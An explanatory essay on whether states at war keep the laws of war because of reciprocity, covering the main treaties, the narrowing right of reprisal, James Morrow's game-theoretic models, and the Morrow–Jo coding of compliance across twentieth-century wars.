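# Reciprocity and compliance with the laws of war in wars between states

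## What are the laws of war, and whom do they bind?

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the treaties and customs that limit what states may do to one another's soldiers and civilians during a war. They govern the treatment of prisoners and the wounded, the choice of weapons and targets, and the behaviour of an army on foreign land. They apply equally to the state that started the war and the state defending itself. No authority above the warring states can make them obey while the war lasts, though courts have sometimes punished individuals afterwards. Governments and lawyers have therefore long disagreed over whether a state must keep the rules when its enemy breaks them. Political scientists have studied twentieth-century wars to find out when states kept them.

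Treaties bind the states that join them, while custom binds every state. Custom arises when states regularly act in a certain way and believe that the law requires it. *Expectations of Reciprocity in the Law of Armed Conflict*, a 2016 political science thesis by Bryan Peeler, describes three principles common to treaties and custom. Distinction requires fighters to identify themselves as fighters and to attack only military targets. Military necessity permits the force needed to defeat the enemy, within the limits of the law. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain.

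### The main treaties

Lawyers traditionally separate "Hague law", on the methods and weapons of war, from "Geneva law", on the treatment of people in the enemy's power. The division is rough, since the Hague treaties also deal with prisoners. Conferences at The Hague in 1899 and 1907 produced the first general codes for war on land. *Hague Convention IV* (1907) obliges captors to treat prisoners humanely and to feed, lodge and clothe them as they do their own troops. It bans poison, pillage, the killing of soldiers who have surrendered and the bombardment of undefended towns, and forbids an occupying army to punish a whole population for the acts of individuals. A state that violates these rules may owe compensation, and is responsible for everything its armed forces do.

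The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. Under it, states remained free to make and store both, as Jean Pascal Zanders (2025) points out in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*.

Geneva law began in 1864 with a convention on wounded soldiers. The First World War exposed gaps in the Hague rules on prisoners, and in 1917 and 1918 enemies filled some of these gaps with special agreements made in Berne, according to an introductory note to the *Geneva Convention on Prisoners of War, 1929*. The *Convention relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War* (1929) is far more exact than the Hague rules. Prisoners must receive the same rations as the captor's depot troops. Marches to the rear should normally not exceed 20 kilometres a day. Representatives of a neutral state may visit any camp and talk to prisoners, as a rule without witnesses, which gives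 each side some means of learning what the other is doing.

On 12 August 1949 states adopted four Geneva Conventions. They protect the wounded and sick on land; the wounded, sick and shipwrecked at sea; prisoners of war; and civilians in enemy hands. Two Protocols followed on 8 June 1977, one for international wars and one for civil wars. The first Protocol writes distinction and proportionality into treaty law, so it covers the bombing and shelling of civilians, which the 1949 Conventions largely did not regulate. Fewer states have joined it than the Conventions. Julie Gaudreau (2003), in *The reservations to the Protocols additional to the Geneva Conventions*, counted 160 parties, and the United States is still not one.

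### Signing, ratifying and reserving

Delegates usually sign a treaty at or soon after the conference that drafts it. Signing shows approval of the text, but a treaty of this kind binds a state only after ratification, the state's formal acceptance of it as binding. A state that did not sign can join later by accession, which has the same effect as ratification. A signed treaty may never come into force. Five powers agreed at Washington in 1922 to outlaw gas warfare, but the treaty failed because France disliked its rules on submarines and refused to ratify it.

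Whether a convention binds a state also depends on when the state joined or left. Under the 1929 convention, a ratification normally took effect after six months, but the outbreak of war gave it effect at once. A state could leave on one year's notice, though not during a war in which it was fighting. The 1907 convention also required a year's notice but did not bar a state from leaving during a war.

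A state may also attach a reservation, a declaration that excludes or changes the effect of a treaty provision for that state. Two states that have ratified the same treaty may therefore have accepted different duties.

### From conditional to unconditional duties

The early codes were bargains among their members. The 1899 Hague code ceased to bind the states in a war once a state outside it joined either side. The 1907 version applied only between parties, "and then only if all the belligerents are parties to the Convention". Lawyers call this the all-parties clause, or *si omnes* (Latin for "if all"). If states A and B have ratified the 1907 convention and are at war, and C, which has not ratified, joins A's side, the convention stops protecting anyone, including A's soldiers held prisoner by B.

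The 1929 prisoner convention removed the clause. In the same example, A and B must still apply the whole treaty to each other, and only their relations with C fall outside it. The 1949 Conventions kept this arrangement, but one of them, the *Geneva Convention Relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War*, also requires parties to apply the rules to a non-party that "accepts and applies" them. Reciprocity thus remained a condition only for states that had not joined.

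The 1925 Protocol on poison gas worked differently. Its parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves", and Zanders reads this as a contract, which one side's breach releases the other from keeping. Many governments made this explicit in reservations, saying they would owe nothing to a state that had not joined, or to an enemy that used the weapons or whose allies did. Britain and the Soviet Union both joined on those terms. The United States, which joined only in 1975, kept a right to reply with chemical weapons but not with biological ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American research organisation, concludes that the reservations and the contractual wording turned the Protocol into a promise not to use such weapons first. The conventions of 1972 on biological weapons and 1993 on chemical weapons replaced that bargain with bans that parties must "never under any circumstances"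 break, and most states have since withdrawn their reservations.

Article 1 of each 1949 Geneva Convention obliges the parties to respect the treaty and "ensure respect" for it "in all circumstances", a phrase that had already appeared in the 1929 prisoner convention. The standard commentary, edited by Jean Pictet of the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes the Conventions as "a series of unilateral engagements solemnly contracted before the world". On that reading, a state can't excuse mistreating prisoners by saying its enemy did so first, because it would still be breaking its promise to every other party.

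### The shrinking right of reprisal

Even under a code without an all-parties clause, a state could lawfully answer an enemy's violation with a reprisal, a normally unlawful act meant to make the enemy stop. The Lieber Code of 1863, written for the Union army in the American Civil War, allowed such retaliation, which it called "the sternest feature of war", but warned that careless use of it would drag both sides toward savagery. In July of that year Abraham Lincoln ordered that a Confederate soldier be executed for every Union soldier killed in breach of the laws of war, and that one be put to hard labour for every Union soldier enslaved.

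Over time lawyers attached conditions to reprisals. *Reprisals in International Humanitarian Law* (2023), a post from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, sets them out. A reprisal must aim to restore compliance, never to take revenge. Other means must have failed, and the state must have warned the enemy. The harm must bear some proportion to the original wrong, although the act need not be of the same kind. Only the highest political or military leaders may order a reprisal. In 1928 an arbitral tribunal applied such tests to Germany's attacks on the Angolan frontier in 1914. It found that Germany had made no prior demand and had responded out of all proportion to the incident it complained of.

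Belligerents have often ignored these limits. In the Second World War, German killing units murdered 2,100 Jews and called it a reprisal for the deaths of 21 soldiers. Critics object that the victims of reprisals are seldom the people who broke the law, and *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law* adds that reprisals tend to set off a cycle of breaches.

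States accordingly narrowed the right of reprisal. The 1929 convention forbade reprisals against prisoners, the 1949 Conventions extended the ban to everyone they protect, and a 1954 convention covered cultural property. The first 1977 Protocol added civilians generally, civilian property, food and water supplies, the natural environment, dams and nuclear power stations. Little of the right remains, though one example in American military handbooks is using a weapon forbidden by the 1907 code against enemy troops still in the field, after the enemy has used it.

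Several governments resisted the last of these steps. Abraham Sofaer, legal adviser to the US State Department, argued in 1987 that a ban on reprisals against civilians would remove a deterrent that protects civilians on every side. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it reserved the right to take reprisals for serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians, after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the opposite view in 2000, reasoning that prosecution is now a better way to compel obedience. It remains disputed whether customary law forbids reprisals against civilians during combat, which would bind states outside the Protocol. The Lieber Institute reports that reprisals have been rare since 1949, with the notable exception of attacks on cities in the Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s.

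### Has reciprocity left the law?

Reciprocity means answering restraint with restraint and violation with violation. In *Reciprocity in international relations*, the political scientist Robert Keohane (1986) used the idea to explain how states can cooperate without a common government, and he distinguished two forms. In specific reciprocity, named partners exchange items of equivalent value in a definite order, as when one country cuts a tariff because another has just cut its own. In diffuse reciprocity, the partners form a group, the values need not match, and the return may come later and from someone else. A reprisal is a form of specific reciprocity. A state that treats prisoners well because it expects other governments to respect it, or to show restraint in some future war, is relying on diffuse reciprocity.

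The jurist Theodor Meron argued in 2000 that the laws of war had undergone a "humanization". Human rights had become part of them, and rules that once served the interests of states now protected individuals whatever their government did. Peeler disagrees with this view but identifies three developments that support it. Courts and commentators treat the central rules as duties that no state may set aside and that each state owes to all others. States have accepted one ban on reprisals after another. They have also agreed to prosecute serious violations wherever they occur, which provides a way to enforce the rules without retaliation. Meron thought the process was incomplete, and doubted that human rights values alone could make war much more humane unless society's own values changed.

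Peeler accepts that states ought to behave this way but denies that they have agreed to. He argues that states dropped the open conditions from the texts but kept others in the definitions that decide who receives protection. Under the 1907 code, for instance, a militia gains the rights of an army only if it obeys the laws of war itself. As evidence from policy, his later book, *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law*, contrasts two American decisions about captured insurgents. In Vietnam, the United States gave prisoner-of-war status to Viet Cong captives, although the Viet Cong did not keep the rules, because it feared for Americans in enemy hands. After the attacks of September 2001, it denied that status to Taliban and al-Qaeda captives. Peeler explains that these groups held few Americans and could do little in return.

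The explanation fits both cases, but two decisions by one government, both about insurgents, cannot show how states behave toward each other. Peeler also reports that the officials who made the decision after 2001 had opposed such status for most of their public lives, so they might have refused it however many Americans were held captive.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Meron's evidence is strongest on what the law requires, and Peeler's on how governments reason when they apply it. In the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025), Peeler notes that Ukraine presents its treatment of Russian prisoners as proof of its respect for the law and expects the same in return. A government can expect this and still accept that its own duty is unconditional.

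### What the studies ask

Legal texts and a handful of cases are not enough to determine how far the law governs conduct, so statistical studies compare many wars. They test three explanations of why a state kept the rules: the treaty changed its conduct, the state was responding to the enemy's conduct, or it had ratified only rules it would have followed anyway. The first two may work together. The political scientist James Morrow, for example, argues that when both sides have ratified a treaty, each knows what to expect of the other, and reciprocity then enforces the treaty.

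Such studies start from a correlation, a tendency of two things to occur together. A correlation between ratifying a treaty and behaving well can appear even when the treaty has no effect. Suppose researchers examine 100 cases of conduct by states that had ratified a prisoner treaty and 100 by states that had not. Rich states, which can afford to feed captives, treat prisoners well in 80 per cent of cases and poor states in 30 per cent, with or without a treaty. If 80 of the ratifiers' cases involve rich states, against 20 of the others, then the ratifiers treat prisoners well in 70 cases and the non-ratifiers in only 40, even though the treaty has changed nothing.

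Wealth in this example is a control variable, a factor that researchers hold constant. When they compare rich states only with rich states and poor states only with poor ones, the gap disappears. This method works only for factors that researchers have thought of and measured.

The third explanation, a selection effect, is difficult to exclude because a government's intentions are much harder to measure than its wealth. States ratify treaties they would have followed anyway, so those that ratify already differ from those that do not. A country with no chemical industry, for example, gives up little by renouncing gas. Peeler cites the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, who hold that governments use legal language to disguise self-interest, and replies that states would not spend so much effort negotiating and defending rules that made no difference. That is a fair point against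 the idea that the law is empty talk, but it does not rule out a selection effect, since negotiators can also spend that effort keeping out rules their governments would break. *Preparing for War*, Boyd van Dijk's (2022) history of the 1949 Conventions, shows them doing so. American delegates disliked any discussion of aerial bombing because they feared that limits would weaken the United States in the Cold War, while the Soviet Union hoped to use the Conventions to curb American air power.

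If both sides in a war kill prisoners, each may be retaliating against the other, or the bitterness of the war may be driving both. The order of events helps to distinguish these explanations when records preserve it. Studies must also separate joint ratification, by both sides, from unilateral ratification, by only one, because under the 1907 clause a state that had ratified owed nothing under the convention to an enemy that had not. Nearly every state has since ratified the 1949 Conventions, so few recent wars allow that comparison.

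## Why would enemies keep rules that nobody enforces?

An army that feeds its prisoners or holds its fire near a hospital gives something up, and nobody can compel its enemy to do the same. In *Order within Anarchy*, Morrow (2014) argues that each side keeps the rules only while doing so serves its interest, which depends on what it expects the enemy to do. On this account, treaties matter because they shape those expectations. Morrow (2002) presented an early version of the theory in *The Laws of War, Common Conjectures, and Legal Systems in International Politics*, and draft chapters from 2009 added the models.

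The theory uses game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its central idea is the equilibrium, a set of choices in which each side's choice is the best reply to the other's, so neither wants to change its own choice alone. The sides must also share a common conjecture, the expectation that everyone will act as the equilibrium requires. In traffic, for example, everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria, so a driver can't choose a side without knowing what the rest will do. War is a harder case because an army may well gain by breaking a rule that its enemy keeps, while a driver never gains by changing sides alone.

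Two American medics in the Second World War wanted to survive, and each acted on what he expected of the enemy. Morrow recounts both episodes in *Order within Anarchy*, drawing on a history of American soldiers. On the river Roer in Germany, one medic put on his Red Cross bib, stood in the open until he was sure the Germans had seen him, and walked out to a wounded man. He went back for a wheelbarrow while men on both banks shouted to each other to hold their fire. One German rifleman kept shooting, but the medic got the man to safety. On the Pacific island of Peleliu, an aidman named Robert Thobaben refused to paint a red cross on his helmet because he thought it would only give the Japanese a target. He carried a carbine instead, which broke the law of war.

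### What a treaty adds

Enemies can form shared expectations through experience alone, but a treaty makes them public and more exact. This matters because the two sides may have different ideas of decent conduct. German medics sometimes killed their own dying men to end their suffering, and American medics did not. An American who saw a German medic do this to a wounded American could easily have taken it for murder and might have retaliated.

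Gaps in a treaty's text can also lead to escalating retaliation. In 1915 Germany released poison gas from cylinders at Ypres, arguing that this was lawful because the Hague rules banned only projectiles that spread gas. Britain and France responded with gas cylinders of their own. In February 1916 France broke the explicit ban by firing gas shells, as Morrow recounts in draft chapters for a New York University seminar, IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009). A treaty can limit such escalation if it settles in advance which acts are violations and when an enemy may answer them in kind.

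Ratification then shows which states accept the standard. A government that means to break a rule has a reason not to ratify, since ratifying would lead its own soldiers to expect a restrained war. Japan signed the 1929 prisoner convention but did not ratify it. Early in 1942 it promised the Allies that it would apply the convention with any necessary changes, but its conduct fell far short of that promise, as its failure to ratify had suggested it would.

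Ratification is a far from perfect signal of what a state wants. Iraq had joined the 1925 Protocol before it used gas against Iran in the 1980s, and a government that hopes to surprise its enemy might ratify to put the enemy off guard. The legal scholar Adam Chilton, reviewing the book, points out that if ratification does reveal what a state wants, that information becomes outdated over time (Chilton, *Gaming the Laws of War*). He adds that ratification would be even less informative if campaigners pressed reluctant governments into it.

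### Soldiers on the battlefield

Morrow divides the problem of restraint into three parts and models each separately. The first part concerns the soldiers who meet in the fighting. *Modeling Minutia* (Morrow 2009), the mathematical companion to the seminar chapters, pairs each soldier at random with an enemy soldier in every round of fighting. The armies are so large that the same two soldiers will almost certainly never meet again. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep a rule or break it, for instance by shooting a man who is trying to surrender.

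| | The enemy soldier keeps the rule | The enemy soldier breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| He keeps the rule | 0 | V |
| He breaks the rule | T − t | −1 |

T is the temptation, or what a soldier gains by breaking the rule against an enemy who keeps it. It lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for matters such as looting. The small t is what a soldier personally loses by breaking the rule. It is spread evenly across the army from 0 to 1, and the soldiers with the highest t are the least willing to break it. V is a negative number, the harm to a soldier who keeps the rule while his enemy breaks it. It is worst on matters where the soldiers themselves are at risk, such as surrender.

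Suppose T is 0.1 and V is −1.2. A soldier who was sure that his enemy would keep the rule would break it only if his own t were below 0.1, which is true of one soldier in ten. More soldiers would break it out of fear that the enemy will, because being the only one to keep the rule (−1.2) is worse than a fight in which both men break it (−1).

Call p the share of enemy soldiers who break the rule. A soldier who keeps it can expect −1.2p. A soldier who breaks it can expect (1 − p)(0.1 − t) − p. Breaking the rule is therefore the better choice when

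t < 0.1 + 0.2p/(1 − p).

Because t is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the right-hand side, capped at 1, is also the share of the army that will break the rule. If the two armies behave alike, that share must equal p, so p² − 0.9p + 0.1 = 0, which has two solutions, about 0.13 and 0.77. There is also a third equilibrium, in which everyone breaks the rule, since a soldier certain to face a violator gets −1 by breaking it and −1.2 by keeping it.

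So the same soldiers, with the same weapons and scruples, may commit violations at a rate of 13, 77 or 100 per cent, depending on how they expect the enemy to behave. Suppose that soldiers respond to what they last saw the enemy do. If they start by expecting half the enemy to break the rule, 30 per cent of them will break it themselves. The other side responds with 19 per cent, and the rate settles near 13. If they start by expecting 80 per cent, then 90 per cent of them break the rule, and after that everyone does. The 77 per cent equilibrium is the tipping point between these two outcomes. Every soldier is better off at 13 per cent, where one who keeps the rule can expect a payoff of about −0.16, than in total breakdown, where he gets −1. No soldier can bring about the better outcome alone, but a treaty that both sides are known to accept may start them below the tipping point.

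Expecting the enemy to comply does not always keep soldiers compliant. If V is −1.5, the equation has no solution and only total violation remains, even when soldiers begin by expecting perfect conduct from the enemy. The tenth who give in to temptation frighten others into joining them, and the share of violators rises from 10 to 16 to 19 per cent and eventually to the whole army.

When V is above −1, a soldier would rather suffer a violation than fight a battle in which both sides commit them. One army may then keep a rule completely while a few soldiers on the other side break it. With T at 0.1 and V at −0.05, for example, a tenth of one army can commit violations without provoking any by the other. Morrow suggests that chemical weapons could be such a case, because a soldier may prefer a small risk of gas to a battlefield where both sides use it regularly.

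In this model, a soldier breaks the rule because he fears what the enemy soldier in front of him will do, never to retaliate for earlier violations. The two armies' rates of violation would still rise and fall together. Expectations, like the bitterness of a war, can therefore make enemies behave alike without either side deliberately responding to the other.

Nobody can observe T or V directly, and a small change in V may determine whether restraint is possible in a war. The model is more useful for comparing subjects of the law with each other than for predicting conduct in a given war.

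### A government and its own soldiers

A government that wants the rules kept has to control the tenth of its army that would break them anyway. In Morrow's second model, the government chooses and announces the chance of catching a violator. A soldier who is caught loses 1, so he breaks the rule only if his t is below T minus that chance. With T at 0.1, a 10 per cent chance of being caught deters everyone, because the penalty is ten times the greatest possible gain.

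Detection costs the government money, and each soldier it arrests is one fewer at the front. In the model, the government's score is the share of soldiers who keep the rule, minus the share it catches, minus the chance of detection multiplied by D, the cost of detecting violations on that subject. D averages 1 across subjects. If D is 0.5, the government scores 0.9 with no policing, about 0.92 with a 5 per cent chance of detection and 0.95 with a 10 per cent chance, so it polices fully. If D is 1.5, the scores are 0.9, 0.87 and 0.85, so it does better not to police.

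Partial enforcement is never best in the models, because the government spends resources on detection and still has violators to punish. It therefore does either nothing or enough to deter everyone, depending on whether D is above or below 1. In practice, even the best disciplined armies commit some violations, as Morrow accepts, partly because courts-martial depend on soldiers who are reluctant to report their comrades. The models are more useful for comparing the subjects the rules cover. They imply that armies should keep rules better when a few senior officers make the decision than when thousands of men act out of sight. They also suggest that a government that wanted its soldiers to commit violations on matters where they are vulnerable would train them to expect the worst of the enemy and leave the treaty unratified.

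### One government against another

A government may also order violations because it thinks they will help it win. The third model treats a war as a series of battles that move the two sides along a line between total defeat and total victory. Either side can give up at any point and leave the stakes, worth 1, to the other. If a side commits violations, it raises its chance of winning the next battle by an amount r and pays an extra cost d. It commits them when

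(value of its position after a win − value of its position after a loss) × r > d.

In a simple example, two evenly matched sides fight along a line of ten steps, and every battle has a cost of 0.01 to each side. If both keep the rules, the position of a side k steps from defeat is worth 0.01k², which is 0.25 at the midpoint and 0.64 two steps from victory. Winning a battle instead of losing it is then worth 0.20 at the midpoint (0.36 against 0.16) and 0.36 one step from victory (1 against 0.64). It is worth only 0.04 to a side one step from defeat, which would still be eight steps from victory after a win.

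Suppose that a violation adds ten percentage points to the chance of winning a battle. If it also brings a loss of 0.01, it is worthwhile at the midpoint, where the gain is 0.02, so the government has no reason to wait and should break the rule on the first day. If the loss is 0.03, the violation is not worthwhile at the midpoint but is worthwhile one step from victory, where the gain is 0.036. The model therefore predicts that most first violations will come early in a war and that late ones will come from the winning side.

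The Iran–Iraq War, Morrow's own example of deliberate violation, doesn't fit the model's predictions well. Iraq invaded in 1980, and Iran's larger population, with volunteer militias in the lead, pushed its army back across the border. Iraq then used mustard gas to stop the Iranian advance, which outside experts first documented in March 1984. That would make it a late violation by a side losing ground. Iran had accused Iraq of using gas within the first two months, and if the accusation was true, the case supports the prediction of early violations. Otherwise, gas may have become more useful to Iraq once it faced massed infantry, whereas the model holds r constant throughout the war.

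Whether an agreement can restrain the two governments depends on who gains from violations. If violations hurt each side more than they help it, both sides keep the rule without any agreement. If only one side gains, the agreement fails. The victim can threaten to reply in kind, but its enemy knows that carrying out the threat would leave the victim worse off. Submarine warfare in the two world wars, for example, helped one side far more than the other. In *A Theory of the Laws of War*, Posner (2002) makes the related point that states with different resources gain from different rules, so they find it very hard to agree on specific ones when drafting treaties.

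Reciprocity can enforce a rule only when both governments gain from their own violations but lose more from the enemy's, a situation game theorists call a Prisoner's Dilemma. The threat of retaliation is weakest when one side is a single battle from victory, because if it wins, the enemy can no longer retaliate. In the example above, suppose that breaking the rule raises the chance that the side at step 9 wins the battle from 50 to 60 per cent but subtracts 0.03 from its expected value, and that retaliation in the following battle would lower the value of step 8 from 0.64 to 0.62. Leaving out the ordinary losses of the battle, the side can expect 0.820 if it keeps the rule (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.64) and 0.818 if it breaks it (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.62 − 0.03), so the threat is just enough to deter it. If the side had a 70 per cent chance of winning while keeping the rule and nothing else changed,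 the figures would be 0.892 and 0.894, and it would break the rule. Stronger states are harder to deter because they are more likely to win the war before the enemy can retaliate.

Enforcement through the threat of reprisals needs no treaty, since two governments could strike such a bargain during the war. Morrow thinks treaties help further because a leader who breaks a public commitment may lose support at home or standing abroad, which is called an audience cost. Audience costs matter more where the Geneva Conventions forbid reprisals, since a state that obeys the ban gives up that threat.

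The three problems also affect one another. A government's promise to spare prisoners means little if its soldiers shoot men who surrender, and the enemy sees only the shooting and can't easily tell whether anyone ordered it. Morrow therefore describes the laws of war as a set of equilibria that support one another. He compares them to a criminal court, where a defendant's best strategy depends on whether judges take bribes.

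### Rival explanations

Realists in international politics agree with Morrow that there is no enforcer, but they draw a bleaker conclusion. John Mearsheimer, one of the best known, holds that institutions can't stop states from seeking power in the short term. On this view, states will break the rules whenever they gain from it, whatever they have signed, so ratification should make no difference to conduct once a study has accounted for military advantage. Morrow answers that this amounts to saying that every such game has only one equilibrium, or that all its equilibria are harshly competitive. In the battlefield model that is true if V is −1.5 and false if V is −1.2, so the realist position looks like a claim that would have to be checked in each case.

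Many legal scholars hold that the law itself exerts a pull toward compliance. Thomas Franck argued in 1990 that states feel bound by rules they regard as legitimate, and that a rule gains legitimacy from being clear, publicly affirmed by states, consistently applied, and part of a wider body of law that explains how to use it. If he is right, a state that has ratified a treaty should behave better even toward an enemy that has not, and should continue to do so for some time after the enemy breaks the rules. Clear rules should also work better than vague ones. Morrow expects this too, but he thinks clarity helps because each side then knows when retaliation is proper. Franck never claimed that states always comply, so scattered violations do not refute his theory, though they make it harder to test. Morrow objects to theories built on norms because most imaginable patterns of behaviour are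 not equilibria, and he argues that a norm that asks states to act against their interests won't last.

Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, whose view is closer to Morrow's, argue in *The Limits of International Law* (2005) that law results from states pursuing their interests and cannot make them act against those interests. They deliberately left out any preference for obeying the law, because they think a wish to obey does not explain why states obey. A 2006 reply, *The Promise of International Law*, called their account deeply pessimistic and found no theoretical reason to think international law ineffective. Morrow groups them with the realists, but they reject that label in *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later* (2021) because they think treaties do help states cooperate. They expect agreements between two states to hold better than agreements among many, and expect compliance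 to fail when power or preferences shift. If they are right, states at war should keep the rules where the enemy can hurt them in return, and ratification should explain little additional compliance in a study that measures states' interests well.

In a short notice, *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, Posner praises Morrow's book and reads it as support for the view that governments follow the law when they would lose more from retaliation than they could gain from a violation. That is a fair summary of how Morrow models governments, but it leaves out soldiers, who can face the same payoffs in two wars and behave well in one and badly in the other because their expectations differ. Morrow accordingly predicts that compliance will be best, and each side's conduct will follow the other's most closely, when both sides have ratified. If only one side has ratified, its enemy has not confirmed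 the expectation of compliance, and the treaty should improve compliance much less.

A strong link between joint ratification and compliance would count against Mearsheimer and, if ratification by one side alone had little effect, against Franck. It would not settle Morrow's dispute with Goldsmith and Posner, because a selection effect could produce the same link. Morrow does not see this as a flaw in the evidence, since he thinks treaties are partly meant to screen out unwilling states. He also claims that knowing who has ratified changes how each side acts. Testing that claim requires comparing enemies with similar interests but different expectations of each other.

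## How is compliance measured from historical records?

Testing Morrow's theory, or any of its rivals, requires a single measure of conduct that applies across many wars. Morrow developed one with Hyeran Jo, a fellow political scientist. *Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo 2006) presents the data and the rules used to code them. The 2009 draft chapters that IILJ posted describe the work in more detail.

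With a team of research assistants, Morrow and Jo read histories and newspaper reports of each war and judged how each side had behaved over the whole war, one subject at a time. They did not try to list every atrocity, because people who commit atrocities usually hide them and enemies accuse each other of things that never happened. They preferred academic histories written decades later, because the historians had often already separated fact from accusation.

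### Splitting wars into cases

One dataset on compliance covers the wars between states listed by the Correlates of War project, an academic effort to record wars and the states that fought them, from the Boxer Rebellion in China in 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. It splits each war into pairs of enemies. The First World War, with 11 Allies and four Central Powers, starts with 44 pairs. The dataset drops pairs that never fought each other, such as the United States and Bulgaria, and treats armies under one command as a single actor, so Portugal, whose troops served under the British, has no pairs of its own. Each remaining pair gives two directed dyads, such as one for Germany's conduct toward France and one for France's conduct toward Germany.

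They then scored every directed dyad on nine issue areas: aerial bombardment, armistices and ceasefires, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct on the high seas, prisoners of war, declarations of war, and the wounded. Each case is one directed dyad on one issue area, such as France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War. Without the dropping and merging, that war alone would give 792 cases (44 × 2 × 9). Many of them would record choices by the same few governments, so the cases are not all independent of one another.

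The coders judged conduct in each issue area by its most recent treaty, even for wars fought before that treaty existed. Torture of civilians in 1912, for example, counts as a major violation under a 1949 convention. Morrow justifies this by arguing that the main principles hardly changed during the century. For aerial bombardment, which no treaty in force covered, the coders used a draft written in Amsterdam in 1938 that no state ever signed. Including aerial bombardment lets Morrow compare issues that have a treaty with one that has none.

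Morrow codes ratification separately, by whether a state had ratified the most recent treaty in force when the war began. Japan ratified the 1907 Hague convention but not the 1929 prisoner convention, so for the treatment of prisoners it counts as a ratifier in the First World War and a non-ratifier in the Second. If several states fought under one command and only some had ratified, he averages their status, giving the stronger states more weight.

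Morrow (2016), a technical companion to the chapters, gives the rules for classifying acts that could fall under more than one heading or under none. Bombing from the air counts as aerial bombardment, but artillery shelling counts as treatment of civilians. Syria's attacks on Israeli civilians in 1967 therefore count as aerial bombardment on the first day of the war and as treatment of civilians from the next day. An attack on a hospital ship counts under both the wounded and the high seas. Accidents count because the law requires armies to take steps to prevent them. The coders recorded a Soviet violation for the destruction of the National Museum in Budapest in 1956, although the Soviet army had not intended it. Acts committed after the fighting ended do not count, so the Soviet Union's detention of Japanese prisoners until 1956 does not affect its score.

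### One case, scored step by step

Each case receives five ratings. Magnitude, the seriousness of the violations, runs from 1 for none to 4 for many major ones. Frequency runs from 1 for none to 4 for violations so massive that the side ignored the rule altogether. Centralization, the authorities' role in the violations, runs from 1 for no violations, through soldiers acting on their own, to 5 for clear evidence that the state decided to break the rule. Legal clarity runs from 1 for no violations to 4 for acts that definitely broke the law of the time. The fifth rating, from 1 to 4, is for the quality of the evidence.

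French use of gas against Germany in the First World War shows how hard it is to fit years of fighting into these ratings. At first the French used gas on a small scale, without central direction, and committed only a few minor violations. From the Battle of Verdun in 1916, they used it more heavily, under central control and in ways that clearly broke the law. Morrow and Jo needed one value on each scale, so they gave priority to the most common kind of violation, then the gravest, then the best documented. They therefore scored France on its conduct from Verdun on.

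The case rates 4 or 5 for centralization because control was central, and 4 for legal clarity because the attacks were clearly illegal. Neither rating enters the compliance score, which is magnitude multiplied by frequency. If a coder rated the later attacks as many major violations (4) that were common (3), the score would be 12. If the early attacks were rated minor (2) and infrequent (2), their score would be 4. Averaging the two periods would give 8, which describes neither, but using only the later score would ignore more than a year in which France held back.

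The scores run from 1, for no violations, to 16. A score of 12 is worse than a score of 6, but nobody can say that it is twice as bad, so Morrow groups the scores into four levels:

- full compliance: a score of 1
- high compliance: scores from 4 to 8, where violations were either minor or infrequent
- low compliance: scores of 9 or 12, where major violations were common but the side had not abandoned the rule
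- noncompliance: a score of 16

### Cases without evidence

For many small wars, the coders found no evidence about the conduct of one or both sides. On five issue areas, they filled these gaps with a standardized coding, a fixed rating for any side without evidence. For prisoners, civilians and the wounded, they assumed some major violations (3) that were infrequent (2), as Morrow expects of any army. For cultural property, they assumed infrequent minor violations, and for the high seas, none. Every standardized coding therefore counts as full or high compliance, and each receives a 0 for quality of evidence.

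In the draft, 528 cases rest on these assumptions and 947 on evidence. Morrow excludes a pair of enemies from his main analysis if both sides have a standardized coding on the subject. If he has evidence for one side, he keeps the pair and uses the assumed value for the other. At least 119 of the 1,066 cases comparing two enemies' conduct contain an assumed value. He ran each analysis three times, once weighting all cases equally, once giving better-documented cases more weight, and once without any standardized codings. He reports similar patterns each time, which is some evidence that the assumptions did not produce them.

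Morrow and Jo handled chemical and biological weapons differently, taking silence in the specialist literature as evidence that a side did not use them, because specialists have investigated accusations of use so thoroughly. They rated the quality of that evidence at 2 and counted these cases among the 947. They also assumed that any state could have acquired such weapons, so an army without gas counts as complying with the ban on it, whereas a state without an air force receives no score for aerial bombardment. This difference is hard to justify for poor states in short wars, which may never have had a realistic chance to use gas.

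Even where evidence exists, it can be indirect. For Serbia's treatment of Austro-Hungarian prisoners in the First World War, Morrow had no detailed account and relied on the prisoners' death rate, which was over two-thirds. Death rates reflect circumstances as well as cruelty. When enemy armies overran Serbia in 1915, Serbia's retreating troops marched about 40,000 of these prisoners across the Albanian mountains as winter approached, and many of the Serbian soldiers died too. In other cases, the coders inferred bad conduct from the small number of prisoners exchanged at the end of a war with heavy fighting. The captor may have killed men who tried to surrender, but perhaps few tried.

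### The overall record

Of the 947 cases that rest on evidence, 385 (41 per cent) show full compliance, 306 (32 per cent) high compliance, 195 (21 per cent) low compliance and 61 (6 per cent) noncompliance. These figures leave out declarations of war, which a state makes or fails to make only once, at the start. They come from the 2009 draft and may differ in the 2014 book. As Chilton describes it, the book has the same design, with nine issue areas and wars from the Boxer Rebellion to 1991. Morrow still ranks the treatment of civilians worst for compliance.

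The 562 cases in which a side committed violations divide as follows:

| | Infrequent (2) | Common (3) | Massive (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor violations (2) | 35 | 4 | 1 |
| Some major violations (3) | 240 | 145 | 9 |
| Many major violations (4) | 26 | 41 | 61 |

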